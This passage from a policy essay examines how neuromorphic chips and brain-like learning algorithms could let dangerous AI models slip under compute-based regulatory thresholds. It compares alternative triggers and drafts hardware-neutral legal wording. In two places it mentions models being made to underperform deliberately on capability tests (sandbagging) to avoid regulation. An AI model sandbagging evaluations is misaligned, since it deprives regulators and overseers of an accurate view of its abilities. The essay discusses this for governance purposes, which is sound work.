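| Chip energy efficiency | 1.4 times | 13.7 years |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 11.5 years |
| Software, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6 times | 9.8 years |
| Software, *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| Software, Ho's best guess | 10 times | 2 years |
| Software, MIRI | 60 times | 1.1 years |

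NorthPole's 2- to 9-fold energy saving over older GPUs equals about two to six and a half years of ordinary progress in chip efficiency. A 100-fold fall in the cost of computation would equal more than a decade of progress in chip prices. But Ho's best guess is that better software cuts the cost of a given capability 100-fold every two years.

These rates also show how much warning regulators would get. Before the new chip arrives, the small developer in the example has a thousandth of the large developer's computation. If chips improve 1.49 times a year and software 10 times, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 14.9 a year. The small developer can then match the large developer's current model after

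ln(1,000) ÷ ln(14.9) ≈ 2.6 years.

A sudden 100-fold gain would leave only a tenfold gap, which would take about 10 months to close. If software improved threefold a year, the wait would fall from 4.6 years to 1.5. Governments would lose most of the time they have to prepare for a dangerous capability before it spreads. These estimates assume that the small developer gets the new chips immediately. If it had to wait three years for the chips, at the faster rate it would already have caught up without them.

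Averages may also overstate how much software progress helps small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most important innovations save more computation in larger training runs. For runs of 10^16 operations, a decade of better algorithms may have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware. At frontier scale, the paper estimates that the gain from algorithms was about 3,360-fold. However, its experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and Ho notes that the frontier estimate extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. Ho also thinks that much of the progress came from better training data, which the paper did not test.

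### Learning with as little computation as a brain

A Grade 3 breakthrough could produce a larger and more sudden gain than any of these. The human brain is usually cited as evidence that this is possible. It runs on about 20 watts, which adds up to about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over 20 years. A training run of 10^26 operations that draws 12 MW for 100 days uses about 8,000 times as much energy.

The brain's energy use doesn't show how much computation it performs. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating this. The method Carlsmith relies on most multiplies three quantities:

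operations per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike.

Multiplying the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 operations per spike gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is necessary at under 10%. The range of 10^13 to 10^17 is equivalent to between a hundredth of an H100 and a hundred H100s, but 10^21 would take a million.

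These figures are for running a brain-like system with enough memory and the right software, which Carlsmith stresses may be very hard to create. We can roughly estimate the computation needed for training by multiplying them by the 6.3 × 10^8 seconds in 20 years, about the time a person takes to grow up. At 10^15 operations per second, the total is about 6 × 10^23 operations, well below every compute threshold in current law. At 10^17, it is about 6 × 10^25, above the EU threshold but below the American ones.

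Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues for a low estimate of the computation needed for human-level AI in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). Byrnes starts with 10^13 to 10^14 spikes crossing synapses each second and allows one operation per spike. Engineers who understood how the brain learns could avoid simulating its neurons, which might save another factor of 100, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. Byrnes therefore treats 10^14 operations per second as a very conservative upper limit. That is about the speed of an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, and Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one would be enough to run human-level AI at human speed.

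In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes extends the argument to training. He expects training a future brain-like system to take about 2 × 10^22 operations, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. Ten H100s at 40% utilization could do that in about two months on only 13 kilowatts. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could then train such a system, and that knowing where all the large data centers are would help governments only slightly.

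One weakness is that nobody has this learning algorithm. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple one exists, because the cortex, the brain's outer layer, looks much the same throughout and the human genome is too small to specify a very complicated design. Another view is that evolution built a lot of finely tuned structure into the brain, which engineers would have to rediscover. Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI is 5 to 25 years away.

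The first working version would also probably be inefficient. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that developers would first get brain-like methods to work on large clusters, possibly combined with language models. The commenter expects a system on a much bigger cluster to be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. If the first version needed 1,000 times as much computation as Byrnes expects, it would take 2 × 10^25 operations and exceed the EU threshold. At Ho's rate of software progress, eliminating that 1,000-fold difference would take three years. Regulators would then get some warning, unless the better algorithms arrived all at once.

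GPUs may also be poorly suited to this kind of AI. A commenter on the 2023 post objects that a GPU reaches its peak speed only when it multiplies dense matrices, whereas spikes in the brain are sparse. If an RTX 4090 had to fetch a one-byte weight from memory for every spike, it could fetch only about 10^12 weights per second, a hundredth of what Byrnes's limit requires.

Byrnes replies that people store surprisingly little information and use only a small part of it at any moment. But he has raised his upper estimate from 10 gigabytes to 100, more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-like AI, estimates that training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory it needs.

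Neuromorphic chips suit sparse spikes and could have an advantage in running the algorithm, but developers could use GPUs without waiting for them. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs would draw about 1.3 MW, too little for satellites to detect reliably, and many start-ups could afford to rent one. Restricting neuromorphic chips would therefore not remove the threat to compute governance, because it would come from the algorithm.

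Hooker (2024) makes a similar criticism without assuming any new hardware. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. A regulator who relied on operation counts alone could miss a dangerous brain-like model even if it ran entirely on ordinary GPUs.

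## Triggers that do not depend on the hardware

An operation count could miss a dangerous brain-like model whatever the hardware, so legislators might want a trigger (a test that decides whether a regulatory duty applies) that measures something else. It could use the model's tested capabilities, the cost or energy of training, the developer's size or the number of users. Legislators could also keep the operation count but include every kind of operation.

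A good trigger gives a result before the model can do harm, is hard to game and is easy to check. It should also treat equally dangerous models alike, whether they come from GPUs, spiking chips or analog arrays. None of the candidates meets all four criteria.

### An example developer

Suppose a company with 60 employees trains the spiking network from the earlier counting example, which has 2 × 10^11 parameters, on digital chips that add integers. The run lasts 100 days, draws 100 kW and costs $4 million. The company spends $40 million a year on research and development and earns $15 million in revenue. Its chips perform 3.6 × 10^24 additions, and the dense-equivalent count, which includes skipped operations, is 1.8 × 10^25. The model is as good as the best commercial models at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

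Nobody could do this today. The chips would have to perform almost 30 times as many synaptic operations per watt as Hala Point, and no known learning method would produce a spiking model that good. But a hardware-neutral trigger has to cover this kind of developer.

### Capability tests

A capability trigger applies when a model does well enough on a set of tasks, regardless of the type of chip used. A trigger based on a hacking test would cover the example company's model, even though the model's operation count is far below California's threshold.

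One test covers only a narrow skill, so a regulator might prefer a composite index. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks by fitting a curve of the form

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model with C equal to D scores 50%. If a is 0.2 and the model is 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, it scores 88%. Fitting all the models and benchmarks together puts them on one scale, even when two models never took the same test. But an index of general ability could miss a model with average overall results and exceptional hacking skills, so a regulator would still need separate tests for particular dangers.

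The main problem is timing. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* that nobody can test a model before training it, and that forecasts of capabilities are unreliable. Proving that a model lacks a capability is also hard, because a small change in the prompt can change the result. Developers can choose favorable tests or make a model deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Thorough testing takes a lot of work, and outsiders need access to the model to check the results.

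A capability trigger can also discourage testing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding one brought them under regulation. Making the tests compulsory would reduce this problem, but the law would then need another trigger to determine who has to run them.

Results also depend on how much computation the model can use for each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra computation while answering could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it. Neuromorphic chips could therefore make existing models more dangerous just by running them faster or more cheaply (Grade 1). With 2.8 milliseconds between tokens, as on IBM's NorthPole rack, a model can generate about 1.3 million tokens in an hour, compared with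 72,000 at 50 milliseconds. A test with a fixed number of tokens would compare models fairly, but a test with a fixed amount of money or time would better show what an attacker could do.

Copies of a model on different analog chips can behave slightly differently, so inspectors should test several chips. If a chip keeps learning after a test, the results gradually become less informative. A sudden rise in the share of its weights that change could be a reason to test it again.

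### Training cost and energy

California's vetoed bill SB 1047 covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar cost test. Both texts applied the cost test in addition to an operation count, so it could only reduce the number of models covered.

Cost has some advantages as a separate trigger. Developers budget for a large run in advance, and accountants can check the bills. But as computing gets cheaper, larger runs fall below a fixed dollar limit. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, $100 million will buy about 7.3 times as many operations in five years. A chip that made computation 100 times cheaper would have a much larger effect, and the example company's $4 million run is already far below the limit.

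The price of training could be hard to establish. SB 1047 valued training at average market prices for cloud computing, which works for GPUs that many companies rent out. A neuromorphic chip that only its designer uses has no market price. The designer could put the chips in a subsidiary that charges it very little to use them. Tax authorities deal with similar arrangements, but the audits are slow and expensive.

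Energy is easier to measure than cost. The total is average power times training time, which for the example company is

100 kW × 2,400 hours = 240 megawatt-hours.

An electricity meter works the same way for every kind of chip, and a developer can estimate total energy use in advance. But energy use does not show how much computation a chip performed. A 100-day run of 10^25 operations uses about 2,900 megawatt-hours at the efficiency of OpenAI's Abilene site, and about 9,100 on H100s at 16-bit precision. If a regulator set the limit at 2,900 megawatt-hours, the example company would use only a twelfth of it, while a developer with older H100s could exceed it with a third of 10^25 operations.

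An energy trigger therefore covers inefficient developers but misses efficient ones, and it would miss more models as neuromorphic hardware became more successful. Regulators could lower the energy limit as chips improved, but the trigger would then cover smaller and smaller training runs on old GPUs.

### Energy per inference

Kashif and colleagues propose their test of energy per inference (energy per output) as a replacement for FLOP counts. The test could help customers compare products, but it would not work as a trigger for duties on AI models.

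In IBM's own test, NorthPole beat an H100 serving one user by a factor of 72.7 on this measure, but both ran the same model. A user with bad intentions could do roughly the same things with either, apart from differences in speed. Larger batches can also lower the figure on a single chip, so a developer could change its regulatory status by serving more users at once.

It is also unclear whether a low or a high energy figure should trigger the duty. If the duty applied below a certain figure, it would cover hearing aids and simple sensors. Large models on old hardware would be covered if it applied above that figure, but only until they moved to better chips.

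More usefully, Kashif and colleagues also suggest that regulators classify systems by whether their weights stay fixed, change through learning or exist as analog states. This would help an inspector decide which checks to use. For example, a hash is enough to identify a digital model with fixed weights, while a model that keeps learning needs repeated tests. The classification would not, however, show which models are dangerous.

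### The developer's revenue or research spending

Entity-based regulation applies to companies instead of individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The trigger could also be based on spending on computing alone.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's case starts from the weaknesses of operation counts. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and the much smaller o1-mini. The smaller model did better than many leading models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Regulators would also have to settle many details, such as whether to count failed training runs or the computation used to create artificial training data. They also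 ask how to count operations for a model that keeps learning after release, a question that a spending trigger avoids.

They also argue that many dangers come from how a company operates. An employee could sabotage its safety systems, or a foreign government could steal a training method. Dozens of small models working together could be as dangerous as one large model. They compare AI developers with banks, whose products change quickly and depend on continuous good management. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve each product separately because a medicine stays the same after it leaves the factory.

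A spending trigger does well on most of the tests. Companies know their budgets before training starts, auditors can check them, and the accounts look the same whatever chips the company uses. A developer might avoid the trigger by labelling some of its research as product engineering, or by dividing the research between several firms. Counting the spending of affiliated companies together would prevent the simplest way of dividing it.

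But the proposal depends on frontier AI staying expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier development to cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and to involve five to ten American firms. That could remain true if neuromorphic chips made inference or conventional training cheaper, because large companies would probably spend the savings on building better models. It would stop being true if a new learning method let small companies reach the frontier. The example company spends only a twenty-fifth of the proposed limit. Lowering the limit to $40 million would cover that company but also many firms with harmless products, and one of the proposal's main attractions is that it spares small firms.

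California's SB 53 uses revenue only to narrow the law, as SB 1047 did with cost. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have both a model above 10^26 operations and at least $500 million in revenue. A company with a spiking model below 10^26 operations would not be covered, however high its revenue. Maldonado reports in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that Illinois's SB 315 and a bipartisan federal draft, the Great American AI Act, use the same operations threshold.

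Revenue is also a worse early warning than research spending. A start-up can train a powerful model with investors' money before it sells anything, and a government laboratory may never have any revenue.

### Number of users

A user count does not depend on the hardware and is fairly easy to check. It also tracks one kind of danger directly, since a fault in a popular model affects more people. Heim and Koessler suggest combining it with training compute so that regulation covers the most widely used models.

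A trigger based on the number of users comes too late to be the only one. A developer has no users during training, when someone could steal the weights, and one skilled attacker can do serious harm with an unpopular model. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can count the people who run copies. Suppose the example company reaches 10,000 business customers in the European Union 14 months after release. That would create a presumption of wide reach under EU law, but criminals would have had more than a year to use the model.

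### A broader count of operations

Legislators could instead keep the compute threshold and define an operation more broadly, with conversion factors for spikes and analog currents. The dense-equivalent count is the most practical choice, because a developer can calculate it before training. Under that count, the example company is above the EU threshold but below the American ones.

The dense-equivalent count solves the problem of units but doesn't account for better learning methods. If the company had found a way to train an equally good model on a tenth of the data, the count would fall to 1.8 × 10^24 and the model would be below every threshold.

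"Effective compute", a version of the capability-equivalent count, is meant to account for better methods. Heim and Koessler think it could one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, but they currently advise against using it in regulation. Researchers have not agreed on which tests to use or when to run them, and developers would have to reveal much about their methods.

### What the EU can already do

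Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can classify a model as posing "systemic risk" even if its training used fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations. To do so, the Commission must decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of high-impact models. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which Heim and Koessler list, include the number of parameters, the training data, test results, the number of registered users and whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU use the model. The annex also allows the Commission to judge training compute from the estimated cost, time or energy of training.

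That last option looks helpful for a chip with no floating-point operations, but it could mislead the Commission. With the example company's 240 megawatt-hours, GPUs would perform only about 8 × 10^23 operations. At the earlier example's price of $1 million per 10^24 operations, the company's $4 million would buy about 4 × 10^24. Both estimates are below the threshold. The Commission would have a much better case if it relied on the hacking tests.

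The company might also have to report the model itself. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Training with more than 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model has them, so a provider whose model meets the definition has to notify the Commission within two weeks even if training took fewer operations. But the company could argue that being good at hacking does not make a model one of the most advanced overall, and the Act sets no test score that would settle the question.

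*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. No designation based on Annex XIII appears to have become public by early December.

Article 51(3) also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and "increased hardware efficiency" as examples. Heim and Koessler think the reference to hardware may rest on a misunderstanding. Cheaper computation could be a reason to raise the threshold, because it brings more developers above it without making their models more dangerous. But a better learning method could be a reason to lower it, because models below the threshold become more dangerous. A successful neuromorphic chip with its own learning method would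 give the Commission both reasons.

It is less clear whether the Commission could use Article 51(3) to change the unit, because Article 3 defines a floating-point operation, and the power covers the thresholds in Article 51 and supplementary benchmarks and indicators. Adding a capability indicator looks legally safer than redefining an operation.

So far, the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to work on the other systemic-risk criteria. By April, the Commission still had not committed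 to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Raising the threshold would spare some conventional developers but leave a low-operation model even further below it, so regulators would have to rely on the other criteria to cover such a model.

### American restrictions without a compute threshold

In 2026 the US government restricted AI models based on what they could do, without using an operation count. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted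 partners. The order says it does not authorize compulsory licenses.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access until July 1. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and received approval for a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to compulsory licensing. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

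People who favor government testing disagree about whether this is progress. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* says a government test of dangerous abilities is a sturdier foundation than the 2023 order. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action against Anthropic arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says the export category for model weights came from the diffusion rule the administration abandoned in May 2025, so the legal basis is doubtful too.

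A hacking test would apply to the example company's model as readily as to a GPU-trained one, but the company would have to volunteer the model, or officials would have to know it was worth testing. The government already knew about Anthropic and OpenAI, but a small company with an unpublicized cluster of spiking chips could release its model before officials had heard of it. If the threshold is classified, a developer also can't tell in advance whether its model is likely to be covered.

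### Whether to keep FLOP as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend training compute mainly as a way to decide which models need a closer look. They compare it with tested capabilities, risk estimates, effective compute and the number of users. The first three are more closely tied to danger, but only training compute is easy to calculate, known before training and possible for a cloud provider to check. They oppose using it to decide which safety measures a developer must take, and think the developer should be able to drop the extra precautions if later tests show that a model is safe.

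Hooker rejects fixed compute thresholds more broadly, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in a passage that Ansari quotes. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer that summarizes the evidence, contrasts compute thresholds with low birth weight, which doctors have directly linked to harm. Better data, fine-tuning and new designs can all improve an AI model without much more training compute. Cohere develops language models, so it has a commercial interest in the rules, and Hooker led its research lab.

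One of its examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B. Falcon has more than 20 times as many parameters, but Llama trained on far more text, so their training compute differs only about fivefold. By the 6ND rule, Falcon's 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama's roughly 15 trillion took about 7 × 10^23. The example is therefore weaker evidence against compute thresholds than the parameter counts suggest, but a fivefold error still matters when the thresholds themselves differ only by a factor of ten.

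Fixed thresholds also cover more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10^26. Regulators could spend most of their time on models well behind the frontier. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that this does little harm if crossing the threshold only means registering with the government, since a mistake usually just leads to some unnecessary paperwork.

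That reply works for models a filter includes by mistake. After a neuromorphic breakthrough, the filter would instead miss a dangerous model, and nobody would test it. Heim and Koessler expect better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and capability gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust. Hooker's objection is much stronger if the link can break suddenly, as it would after a Grade 3 breakthrough. Heim and Koessler accept that other measures become more important if training compute stops predicting performance. The practical answer is to keep the operation count for the large runs it identifies well and add another way to find the dangerous models it misses.

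*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level on broad tests with less computation than before. Suppose the example company's model matched a conventional one that took 10^26 operations. Its dense-equivalent count is about 5.6 times lower, so a regulator could reduce the threshold by that factor. But a lower threshold for everyone would also cover much less capable conventional models. Separate thresholds for different learning methods would avoid this, but would lead to arguments about which method a developer had used.

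### The example company under each trigger

| Trigger | Company's figure | Limit | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point operations, EU definition read literally | 0 | 10^25 | No |
| Integer or floating-point operations, California | 3.6 × 10^24 | 10^26 | No |
| Dense-equivalent operations with the EU limit | 1.8 × 10^25 | 10^25 | Yes, before training |
| Training cost, as in SB 1047 | $4 million | $100 million | No |
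| Training energy, set to match 10^25 operations at Abilene | 240 MWh | 2,900 MWh | No |
| Research spending, Ball and Ramakrishnan | $40 million | $1 billion | No |
| Revenue, SB 53 | $15 million | $500 million | No |
| Business users in the EU | 10,000 after 14 months | 10,000 | Yes, but late |
| Hacking test | Level with the best models | Set by the regulator | Yes, if someone tests it |

The two useful results are the dense-equivalent count and the hacking test. The count is available early but would fail if the learning method improved again. The hacking test would still work, but the regulator needs an easy-to-apply rule for choosing which developers to test.

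### Draft wording for a hardware-neutral definition

A law could combine them as follows. The figures are illustrative.

1. A developer must notify the regulator before training a general-purpose AI model if it expects the training to take more than 10^25 operations, or if it and its affiliates plan to spend more than $10 million that year on developing such models.
2. A general-purpose AI model is a "covered model" if (a) its training took more than 10^25 operations, or (b) it performs at least as well as the regulator's reference model on a test for any listed danger.
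3. An "operation" is one addition or one multiplication in the matrix products that the model's structure requires during training. It counts whatever the number format or physical process, and even if the hardware skips it. Time steps that repeat the same input count once.
4. The developer must run the tests before release, on the type of hardware that customers will use and within limits on tokens and cost that the regulator sets. It must repeat them every six months while the model keeps learning.
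5. A model that meets only condition 2(a) stops being covered if the regulator accepts test results showing that it performs below every reference model.

The example company would have to notify the regulator on both grounds, and the model would meet both conditions in clause 2. If its learning method needed only a tenth of the data, the company would still have to notify the regulator under the spending test, and the hacking test would still cover the model. The low spending limit would cover many harmless developers, but at first they would only have to send a notice and run the tests.

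Clause 3 suits networks that calculate in layers, including spiking ones, but not every physical system. A simulation of an equilibrium-propagation circuit might need 20 or 200 steps to settle, depending on the accuracy required, so the operation count could vary tenfold. The regulator would have to publish a standard simulation for each such design.

If the reference models in clause 2 stay fixed, ordinary progress will eventually bring hundreds of models under the law. If the regulator replaces them with the latest models, as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities seems to require, a model that could help a criminal this year might be exempt next year without becoming any safer. Fixed references make more sense for specific dangers, with a procedure for removing each reference once society has adequate defenses against that danger.

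Developers would also have a strong reason to make their models underperform, since a low score could remove the duties under clause 5. The regulator would need staff who could repeat some of the tests and try to draw out hidden abilities. Specialized models would need their own rule because they fall outside the definition. Heim and Koessler note that AI tools for biology generally need about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models, and that it is uncertain whether compute thresholds suit such tools.

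The $10 million spending limit would fail if brain-like learning became as cheap as Byrnes expects. Ten H100s for two months would cost about $29,000 at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, so a small team could stay far below the limit even after paying salaries. A limit low enough to include that team would require many start-ups and university departments to file notices.
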